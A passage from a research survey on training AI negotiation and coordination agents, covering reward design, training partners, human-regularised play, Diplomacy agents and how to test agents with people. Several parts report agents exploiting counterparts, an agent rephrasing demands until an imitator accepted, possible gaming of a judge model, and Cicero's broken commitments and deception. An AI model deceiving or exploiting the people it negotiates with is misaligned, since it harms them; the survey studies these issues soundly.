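They first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the imitator. They then trained four more agents with these two as partners, to cover every combination of two rewards and three partners. If a training conversation reached 20 messages, it ended and both sides got zero points. The imitator usually agreed to whatever it was offered, so agents trained against it seldom reached the limit. The selfish partner compromised much less readily.

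About 100 people recruited through Prolific bargained with each agent, and nobody took part twice. Scores count failed negotiations as zero.

| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
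| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |

The fair reward raised people's average from 5.16 points to 5.73, a statistically significant difference, without detectably reducing the agents' own earnings. Selfish agents earned more in the deals they closed, 6.79 points against 6.28, but lost this advantage through failed negotiations.

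The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner failed about half as often as the other selfish agents, and people earned more with it than with any other agent. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it learned to give way because its partner would not. In one conversation, the person wanted only the book. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then settled for the ball and two hats. It got 7 points and the person got the maximum of 10.

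Chawla and colleagues call this agent superior to the others, but its joint welfare was only slightly higher than that of the best fair agent (12.09 against 11.91, with standard errors of 0.48 and 0.43). These results better support the conclusion that changing the partner helped about as much as changing the reward.

The fair reward had one clearer advantage, in people's ratings. People who dealt with fair agents were more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agent more, and both differences were large relative to chance. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner nearly matched the fair agents on these ratings. The difference in ratings could matter to a principal who wants repeat business, even when the scores are the same.

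### Searching for a fair offer

*A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) presents FDHC, a method that aims for the deal that makes the smaller of the two sides' gains as large as possible, without training on human negotiations. Shea and Yu tested it as the seller of a used car. The seller could not accept less than $12,500 and the buyer could not pay more than $13,500, so the fair price was the midpoint, $13,000.

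FDHC does not know the buyer's limit. It estimates the surplus from the offers so far and updates the estimate as the buyer responds. To choose an offer, it works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 suggests five offers that seem reasonable at this point in the conversation.
2. A neural network trained by self-play estimates how much reward each offer will eventually bring.
3. A tree search follows promising offers and possible replies, using an exploration formula like that of the DeepMind agents, and picks the offer with the highest value.
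4. GPT-3.5 writes a message containing the chosen offer.

The language model's role is to keep the offers normal. Shea and Yu call an offer "human-compatible" if a person in the same position might make a similar one. For example, a seller of a car worth thousands of dollars would rarely name a price down to the cent, although game theory allows it. The definition doesn't cover whether people would accept the offer or deal with the agent again.

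The reward equals the smaller of the two gains if the agent gets at least its fair share, and *minus* the smaller gain if it gets less. If the two sides are splitting ten points and get nothing without a deal, the agent earns 5 for a 5–5 split and 4 for 6–4, as intended, but −4 for 4–6 and only −1 for 1–9. Taken alone, the formula makes a slightly unfavourable deal worse than a terrible one, and worse than no deal. FDHC has a separate rule for its last turn, when it accepts any price more than $100 above its limit or offers that price itself. A builder who copied the reward without this rule could get an agent that refuses reasonable deals.

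Thirty people negotiated with both FDHC and GPT-4. The fairness score is the gap between the two sides' gains as a fraction of the surplus, multiplied by −1, so the best possible score is zero.

| Seller | Average price | Fairness | Quality as a negotiator (1–5) | Human-likeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $12,702 | −0.61 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| FDHC | $13,032 | −0.30 | 4.10 | 3.93 |

Only the difference in fairness was statistically significant. The human ratings therefore provide little support for the abstract's claim of improved negotiation quality, and no evidence that people found FDHC more human-like.

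FDHC split the surplus more fairly than GPT-4 because it bargained harder as the seller. On average, GPT-4 kept about $200 of the $1,000 surplus, while FDHC kept about $530. The method corrected an agent that gave too much away, so the experiment does not show how much a hard bargainer would give up by being fair.

The results cannot show how often people would refuse FDHC's offers. Shea and Yu removed conversations in which someone walked away from a profitable deal, which they called irrational or a misunderstanding. All of these conversations involved GPT-4, so the filter did not hide refusals of FDHC, but a test of human-compatible behaviour should count refusals of profitable deals.

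### When the other side takes advantage

Other agents may exploit a generous one. In Sunder and colleagues' tests, a prosocial agent trained against other prosocial agents scored 0.65 when paired with a copy of itself. When it faced a selfish agent trained against other selfish agents, it scored 0.44 and the selfish agent scored 0.75.

People took less advantage of the same prosocial agent. They outscored it in 51% of deals and scored lower in 37%, but the average scores were close, at 0.62 for people and 0.58 for the agent. The agent also earned as much as one of the selfish agents. A principal might still worry that people who dealt with it every day would learn to bargain harder, and three games per person are too few to test that.

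META made selfish offers early and generous ones later. With people, it scored 0.57 to their 0.56 and reached a deal in 88% of games. But it followed the same sequence with all four trained agents, regardless of how they behaved, so anyone who noticed the pattern could wait for the generous offers, as Chang's agents learned to do.

Conditional generosity is a better answer to the objection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate with counterparts who cooperate and to retaliate against those who don't. In one of their games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and which player values them more varies between rounds. If the players always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always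 demand all ten, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5.

The method, Advantage Alignment, keeps each agent's own payoff as the reward but changes how training assigns credit. Let A₁(t) be how much better than average the agent's action in round t turned out for the agent, and A₂(t) the same for the other side. Ordinary training credits the action with A₁(t). Advantage Alignment credits it with

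A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ gives recent rounds more weight and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum is positive when the agent has recently done well, and actions that help the other side then earn extra credit. When the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and actions that hurt the other side earn extra credit.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
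|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent scored 50.6 points against the unconditional cooperator but only 30.0 against the reciprocal agent. When Piche and colleagues trained a new self-interested agent against a fixed reciprocal one, it learned to cooperate because cooperating scored more points. The reciprocal agents were not entirely fair, though, averaging 44.9 points against unconditional cooperators, who got 37.1.

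The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with a different family of models failed. Piche and colleagues tested only programs, not people, and their games have many rounds in which to return a favour. In a single negotiation with a stranger, an agent can return concessions only within that conversation, and a person may not recognise a tougher offer as retaliation.

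### What builders reward in language models

Language-model negotiators are still commonly rewarded for their own payoff, and this can work very well for the principal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did. Builders can soften this reward by changing how it rises with payoff. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) scores each deal against a reference agreement for that scenario, and the reward changes fastest near the reference, so gaining points far beyond a good deal brings relatively little extra reward.

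Other rewards depend on a judgment of the negotiation. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a language model scored how well each agreement served a collective goal, and failed negotiations earned zero. The agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97% during training. However, when the training judge was compared with a stronger model on 100 conversations, the two gave the same score only about 28% of the time, though their scores were within one point in more than 80% of cases. An agent trained on such scores may learn to suit the peculiarities of one judge's scoring.

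*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a buyer's score to human choices. Twenty people compared pairs of negotiations, and the researchers used their answers to weight three things: the buyer's surplus, how far the price had moved, and whether the buyer got the item it wanted, which received the most weight. The score predicted people's choices better than profit alone, but it has no term for the seller. Fitting a reward to human preferences does not make an agent considerate unless the people also judge how it treats the other side.

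Even with the reward fixed, the training settings can affect whether the agent's gains come at the other side's expense. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to maximise their own payoff, with a penalty of 0.3 for no deal. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the model, and tested the sellers against two language-model buyers not used in training. The table shows how each side's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed from the untrained model in scenarios where both the trained and untrained sellers reached a deal.

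| Seller's size | Learning rate | Seller | Buyer | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | Standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion parameters | Standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 12 billion parameters | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion parameters | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the standard learning rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88% to 93% of the seller's gain. At the tripled rate, it was about half the seller's gain, and joint welfare rose. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, trained the standard-rate sellers for longer, and chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the learning rate may not have caused the difference. But all four sellers had the same reward and gained similar amounts, so a builder could not have worked out how much the buyers lost from the reward formula or the seller's score.

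## Choosing training partners and using human data

A builder can change how an agent behaves without changing its reward, as Chawla and colleagues did by giving a selfish agent a more stubborn training partner. Training partners can be other programs, made as varied as possible, or models of people built from records of human play. Most tests of these methods with people have used cooking and board games rather than bargaining.

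### How self-play settles on private conventions

In MacQueen and Wright's matching game, two players score only if both choose *a* or both choose *b*, and the convention that self-play settles on depends on chance. An agent starts by choosing almost at random, and may happen to choose *a* 55% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so *a* succeeds 55% of the time and *b* only 45%. Training makes *a* more common, and the copy changes in the same way, until the agent always chooses *a*. An agent that happens to start by choosing *a* 45% of the time ends up always choosing *b*.

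Complex games contain many such choices, and the results can be impossible for a newcomer to guess. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints about their cards. Agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. A negotiating agent might likewise learn to open by demanding everything, just to signal that talks have begun. A copy of the agent would ignore the demand and make a sensible offer, but a person might be insulted and leave.

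DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained with no human examples, shows how much such conventions can lower the score of a player who doesn't share them. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* describes a test in which one DORA agent joined six agents from a second run of the same training program. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the points. The lone agent averaged 7.5% when it came from one run and 3.2% when it came from the other. The runs differed only in their random starting numbers, so a person joining six such agents could hardly expect to do better.

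### Cooking with a copy and with a person

Carroll's team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each delivery. Neither cook can gain at the other's expense, so an agent that does badly with a person is wrong about how people behave rather than exploiting them.

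As in bargaining, a partner's mistake can hurt both players. In one of the team's examples, the agent tries for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner's help. When the partner makes the wrong choice, both get 1.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the records in two and trained one neural network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as the agent's training partner. The other stood in for a person in simulated tests, so that the agent was tested with a partner it had not trained with. The agent began training with a copy of itself, which the researchers gradually replaced with the imitator. They compared this agent with agents trained by self-play and by population-based training, in which a group of agents learn together and copies of the best replace the worst.

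Agents that trained only with other agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. Paired with the stand-in for a person, they struggled to match the score of a plain imitator, while the agent trained with human data did much better. Sixty people from Mechanical Turk then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data scored higher in three of the kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. In some kitchens, people scored higher with this agent than with another person.

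Carroll and colleagues suggest why, based on informal observations. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The agent trained with human data used both pots and could lead or follow.

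People learned the agents' habits during the games, which the imitator could not do. This may explain why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the imitator. It also means that a good score does not show whether the agent or the people adapted. An agent may do well because people have learned to keep out of its way, and in a negotiation they would lose points by doing so.

Human data also helped the agent less when the imitator it trained with was a poor model of people, as it was in two kitchens. The researchers also tested a planning program that chose its moves using a model of its partner. It did well when the model was exact but got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong.

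The results may have another explanation. An imitator behaves more erratically than a trained copy, so it exposes the agent to more situations, and that might help even if the imitator does not resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Varied partners without human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested whether variety could be enough. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

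1. Train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random starting numbers.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score as much as it can with partners drawn from them.

The separate runs produce partners with different conventions, and the saved versions vary in skill. Because the partners no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them. PSRO, which produced four of the DeepMind negotiators, also trains against frozen policies, but each new policy responds to the earlier ones.

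The next table compares the average number of soups delivered in simulated tests by the full method and by a version that left out the untrained and half-trained partners.

| Partner in the test | All three versions in training | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

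The range of skill mattered more than the number of runs. With all three versions included, cutting self-play runs from 32 to 4 lowered deliveries with the imitator from 10.6 to 8.4, while raising them to 128 gave 10.8. Training with 32 expert partners but without their weaker versions produced an agent that did less than half as well.

The researchers then recruited 114 people through Prolific, who each played 20 one-minute games and earned 10 cents per soup. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitator. They also preferred it to all of these, though the preference over the imitator-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

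People delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the imitator-trained one, but when asked, they clearly preferred working with the imitator-trained agent. Some participants said that certain partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

These results make the variety explanation more plausible, but they do not show that human data are unnecessary, because they compare a method that used a lot of computing with one that had few human records. The imitator in this study learned from half of five games per kitchen, compared with half of about 16 in the Berkeley study. Fictitious Co-Play needed 32 full training runs before the final agent could start training.

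Strouse and colleagues also warn that the method may produce poor partners if the reward does not match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so partners rewarded for deliveries all make it. An agent trained with them spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. To fix this, the paper adds training partners whose preferences differ from the official score.

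In bargaining, some people refuse an offer of 3 points out of 10. Partners trained only for points learn to accept such offers, so adding more of them will not teach an agent that people refuse. Untrained partners, which are only clumsy when cooking, might even teach a harmful lesson in bargaining. They accept offers at random, so a self-interested agent can earn more by making lopsided demands. Strouse and colleagues tested their method only with a shared reward, so a builder who wants to use it for negotiation should vary what the partners value as well as how skilled they are.

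### Newer ways to find useful partners

Independent training runs may also settle on similar conventions. CoMeDi avoids this by rewarding each new partner for doing well with its own copy and badly with earlier partners, while discouraging it from deliberately sabotaging unfamiliar partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people. Only the CoMeDi agent beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The ordinary self-play convention worked well in about half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

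Other researchers generate partners instead of training each one separately. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that can learn to generate partners from simulated agents, human data or both. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds an adversary to this approach. Its study with 40 people drew each agent at random from five training runs, so the comparison depends less on one unusually good or bad run.

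Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, so that it could not rely on habits suited to just one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this idea with varied partners. It reports that the combination worked better than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, in a study where 73 people played with agents trained by all six. The builder of a negotiating agent could similarly vary the number of turns, the items and what each side gets without a deal. But the players in these studies shared one reward, so they had no reason to take anything from each other.

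### Penalising departures from human play

Human-regularised training uses human data in a different way. The builder first trains a model of how people play, which gives a probability τ(a) to each action *a*. The agent's policy π then has to maximise

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's policy is from the human model:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

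The divergence is zero when the agent plays exactly as the model does, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people seldom make. The weight λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This means that r(a) − λ × ln(π(a) / τ(a)) must be equal for all actions, where r(a) is the expected reward of action *a*. Rearranging gives

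π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(r(a) / λ).

The agent therefore starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions with higher rewards. A very large λ makes it copy people, while a λ close to zero makes it pick the action with the highest reward.

Suppose, as a small example, that people playing the ultimatum game offer 1 to 5 points with the invented probabilities below. The agent expects the other side to accept any offer, so it expects to earn 9 points by offering 1.

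| Offer | Expected reward | People | Agent, λ = 1 | Agent, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5% | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 8 | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | 11% | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 35% | 5% | 25% |

For the offer of 1 at λ = 1, the formula gives 0.05 × e⁹, or about 405. The values for all five offers add up to about 1,096, so this one gets 37% of the weight. Always offering 1 would earn a reward of 9 minus a penalty of ln 20, which leaves 6.0. Copying people exactly would earn 6.2 with no penalty. The mixture in the table does better than either, with an expected reward of 7.8 minus a penalty of 0.8, which leaves 7.0.

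λ is on the same scale as the reward. If a builder doubles the number of points in the game, λ must double too, or the agent will move further from human play.

The formula also rules out any action to which the human model gives zero probability, however much it would earn. This may exclude a nasty tactic, but also a useful trade that nobody in the records happened to make. The penalty depends only on how rare an action is, so it is the same for a generous offer as for an equally rare greedy one. It therefore does not make an agent fair unless the people in the records were fair.

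### Why staying near human play can pay

The agent in the example expects people to accept every offer, but they refuse low ones. The next table shows what it would earn on average if people accepted offers at the illustrative rates used earlier. The last column is for an agent whose expected reward already accounts for those refusals.

| Penalty | Agent that expects no refusals | Agent that expects people's refusals |
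|---|---|---|
| λ near 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| λ = 1 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| λ = 4 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Exact copy of human play | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The penalty raises earnings for the agent that mispredicts people. Human proposers seldom offer 1, partly because they expect a refusal, so their offers contain information about how people respond. The penalty passes some of that information to the agent without anyone giving it a model of the responder.

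An agent that already predicts refusals correctly gains nothing from this information. Moving it towards human play lowers its earnings from 5.4 to 5.1 at λ = 1, because people do not always make the most profitable offer. Staying near human play therefore lowers performance only to the extent that the agent's estimate of its reward is accurate, which is seldom the case for an agent trained with copies of itself.

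### From imitation to Diplodocus

The main evidence that this works beyond a toy example comes from a series of Diplomacy agents. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) began the series with DipNet, described in *No Press Diplomacy*. DipNet learned from more than 150,000 human games. A second version, which then continued training by self-play, became stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. Human data had given it a good start, but nothing in the self-play training kept it close to human play.

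DORA, trained without human data, averaged 11.0% when it played alone against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games. A single SearchBot averaged 1.1% against six DORAs. The researchers also trained a version that started from human games. It did best when they tied its candidate moves to a fixed model of human play and stopped training early. That version averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Human data had led it to a style that worked with human-like players but not with DORA.

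*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, which applies the penalty while the agent searches for its next move. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the useful values of λ are small. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as a pure imitator, and its score was 1.4 times the imitator's. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the same kind of search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. The opponents were imitators, so these scores do not show how the agent would perform with people.

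The same researchers found that searching ahead could make a model more human-like in chess and Go. It raised the share of strong players' chess moves that the model predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the share for Go professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. Good players also look ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves does not fully capture this.

Bakhtin and colleagues then added the penalty to self-play training to produce Diplodocus. They assumed that players differ in how closely they follow the human model, so during training they drew each player's λ from a range of values. The finished agent predicts other players' moves under the same assumption but chooses its own with a very small λ, usually 0.0001. It therefore models the others as people of varying skill and plays close to its best response to them.

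Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. BRBot, one of the agents used for comparison, learned a best response to a model that imitated people.

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
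| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving human play | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with a wider range of λ | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Imitators as the other players | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Diplodocus-High scored 14 points more than DORA, with a standard error of about 5 on the difference, which is good evidence that human data helped. Its 4-point lead over BRBot could easily be chance, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone does not clearly separate them. In games among programs, which gave more precise estimates, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, while BRBot scored 18%.

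If the difference is real, one likely reason is that imitators make blunders people would avoid. BRBot learned to exploit those blunders, much as Lewis and colleagues' agents learned to rephrase a demand until an imitation model accepted it. In Diplodocus's training, the other players also searched ahead, so they made fewer such mistakes.

Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This is some evidence that a strong agent can also be a welcome partner, although three experts are a very small sample. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

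The method does less to prevent exploitation. Diplodocus draws its candidate moves from a policy trained to stay near human play, but it makes its final choice among them with almost no penalty for departing from human play. To limit how much a negotiating agent takes, its builder would have to apply a substantial penalty to the agent's own offers.

The model used in the penalty should also stay fixed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to Hanabi, always measures the penalty against the original model that imitates people. If that model were updated along with the agent, both could drift away from human conventions while the penalty stayed small.

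### How Cicero won, and how honest it was

Cicero, which Meta announced later in 2022, combined this kind of planning with a language model to play full Diplomacy and negotiate in English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. News coverage credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's messages were the reason. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could exchange messages. In some games the three could write freely, in others only messages about moves got through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

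The content of the messages made little difference. Messages about moves worked best, but they gained a player only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. However, copies of Cicero share the same planner, so they may need to send one another less information than they would need to send a person.

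The researchers also ran about two dozen games with people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players. But people could reliably tell which player was Cicero, and its messages were more like transactions than attempts to build an alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it won mainly through strategy.

A program measured honesty by picking out the moves a player promised in a message and checking whether they appeared in the player's final orders. People also labelled their own messages as truthful or deceptive. A player counted as persuaded when they changed a planned move to one that someone else had suggested. Cicero was less deceptive and less persuasive than the people it played against.

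This does not make Cicero fully honest. Its language model wrote messages to match the moves Cicero was planning, but the plan could change before the turn ended. The researchers count an unannounced change as a broken commitment, even if the player did not intend to deceive. A person who relied on the message would lose out either way. Diplomacy players also expect betrayal, so being more honest than they are is a low standard for an agent that negotiates contracts. A builder who wants promises kept would have to make them binding or penalise the agent for breaking them.

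### What records of human play leave out

Records of human play include people's mistakes, and a model trained to imitate that play may add more. Jacob and colleagues note that the strongest model in a well-known series of chess imitators still plays worse than the people it learned from. Carroll and colleagues' imitators sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, and the researchers had to add a rule that made them move at random when stuck. A heavy penalty for departing from an imitator's behaviour can make an agent repeat such errors.

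The records also include whatever unfairness was normal where the builder collected them. Suppose the human probabilities in the ultimatum example were reversed, so that 35% of people offered 1 and only 5% offered 5. At λ = 4, an agent would then offer 1 or 2 about half the time, even if it knew how often people refuse and would earn most by offering 4, so the penalty would reduce both its offers and its earnings. Something similar could happen with real data, because Gneezy and colleagues' proposers ended up giving away only 28% of the tokens once they had a second responder to turn to. A builder who used only those games would teach the agent that such a split is ordinary.

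A new kind of negotiation may have no records. Diplomacy had more than 150,000 human games, but most products will start with far fewer. The human model still gives probabilities in situations it has never seen, so the penalty there keeps the agent close to guesses. A smaller λ where data are scarce would let the agent depart further from the human model, but its reward estimates may also be poor there if they come from self-play. Varied artificial partners are most useful in such cases, provided some refuse bad deals.

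Finally, the imitators in the Overcooked studies learned from games between people, and people may behave differently towards a machine. People adapted to the Overcooked agents in ways that the imitators did not. In Sanfey's ultimatum experiment, participants refused unfair offers less often when they came from a computer. Carroll and colleagues suggest retraining the human model on new games between people and the current agent. This would make the model's predictions more accurate, but people's behaviour could change again with each new version of the agent.

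If people concede more to software than to one another, the new records would also make it easier for a negotiating agent to exploit the difference. A builder can reduce this risk by keeping two models. A model of how people respond to the agent can predict whether they will accept its offers, while a separate model of what people offer one another sets the penalty on those offers.

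## Testing the agent with people

Records of past negotiations can't show how people will treat a finished agent, because people may adapt to it or concede more to it than they would to a person. To find out, a builder has to let people negotiate with the agent. A good test can also distinguish an agent that misjudges people from one that exploits them.

### Setting up the test

A test needs five things:

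1. People who bargain with one another under the same rules, to show what they concede to each other.
2. Payment that depends on the deals people make.
3. A random order of opponents.
4. A stated choice about whether people know they face a machine.
5. Averages that count every negotiation, including those that fail or run out of time.

Comparing an agent with people is most informative when both face the same starting positions. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recorded the starting conditions of each game between people and reused them for software, so neither could benefit from an easier draw. Waiting times should match too, because time-outs are hard to interpret when only one side faces a delay.

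Qian and colleagues paid people for one of their two games, chosen at random. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, did the same with one round out of ten. Each game or round then carries the full stake, so nobody can relax after earning enough in earlier ones. The payment should depend on the person's own points. Sunder and colleagues instead paid people for outscoring the agent.

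Random order matters because people change with practice. In a 2021 experiment with the card game Hanabi, described in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues found that teams scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people made lower opening offers as the rounds went on. An agent that everyone met last would have looked better in the Hanabi experiment and received lower opening offers in Fu's. Randomising the order spreads these effects evenly across agents, but a harsh opponent may still change how someone treats the next one. Giving each person only one agent avoids this but requires recruiting more people.

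Knowing that they are dealing with a machine can change people's responses in either direction. In Sanfey's experiment people were more forgiving of a computer, but Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others in which people refused disadvantageous offers from AI more often than comparable ones from people. This knowledge can also affect trading in a market. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* mentions an experiment in which prices became efficient when people knew that computer agents were trading. The simplest choice is to tell participants whatever the firm will tell its customers. A builder who wants to measure the effect can tell a random half of participants that the agent is a machine.

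The averages should include failed negotiations at their no-deal value, usually zero. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by driving away everyone who would have accepted only a modest deal.

### How many games it takes

The intervals in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, the Deal or No Deal study, allow a rough calculation. Each agent finished about 109 games, and the 95% interval for DQN's score extended about 0.57 points either side of the average. That half-width is roughly 1.96 × σ / √n, where n is the number of games and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from game to game. So

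σ ≈ 0.57 × √109 / 1.96 ≈ 3.

Suppose the true averages of two agents differ by δ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

games. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the test's power.

| True difference in points | Games needed per agent |
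|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 564 |
| 0.25 | 2,258 |

DQN earned about half a point more than Fair. The study had 109 games per agent, and with that many, a real difference of this size would reach significance only about 23% of the time. Confirming it would take about 560 games per agent, five times as many.

Those figures leave out games that ran out of time. If 15% of games timed out and counted as zero, scores would vary more, and the test would need about 820 started games instead of about 560 finished ones.

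The formula also assumes that a different person plays each game. If everyone plays both agents once, some of the differences between people cancel out. Assuming, for illustration, a correlation of 0.2 between a person's two scores, about 450 people would be enough. If each person plays the same agent repeatedly, more games are needed, because a person's later games add less new information. With five games per person and the same correlation, each agent would need about 1,000 games.

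At the study's rates of pay, 560 people playing all five agents once would earn about $3,200 in total, before the recruitment platform's fees.

Agreement rates need their own sample size calculation. Telling a rate of 96% from one of 90% takes about 280 negotiations per agent. A builder who tests six unrelated measures has about a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck, so it helps to name the main measure in advance. Fu and colleagues registered their design publicly before running the experiment.

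To show that an agent treats people *as well as* a person would, the builder should first decide how large a loss to people would matter, say half a point, and then check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large or larger. A non-significant difference is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a loss.

### What each measure misses

No single number covers both performance and treatment of people, so a test should report several.

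| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Agent's payoff | Whether the agent found better deals or took a larger share of the same ones |
| Person's payoff | What the person would have earned from another person |
| Agreement rate | How lopsided the deals were |
| Rejected offers | Whether a refusal was ordinary haggling or a sign of anger |
| Perceived fairness | Anything people do not notice or cannot see, such as what the deal was worth to the agent |
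| Willingness to deal again | How good the person's alternatives were |

Researchers should keep the full record of offers as well as the totals. Two agents with the same rate of rejected offers may differ greatly if one makes small concessions after each refusal and the other repeats its demand. The record also shows how much time a person had left to answer.

Human-compatible behaviour includes being predictable to people, but none of the six measures covers it. Researchers can test this directly by asking people to predict the agent's next offer and paying them for accuracy. Fu and colleagues asked participants for predictions before their experiment began, and the participants overestimated how much the AI would offer them.

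### Similar totals, different bargaining

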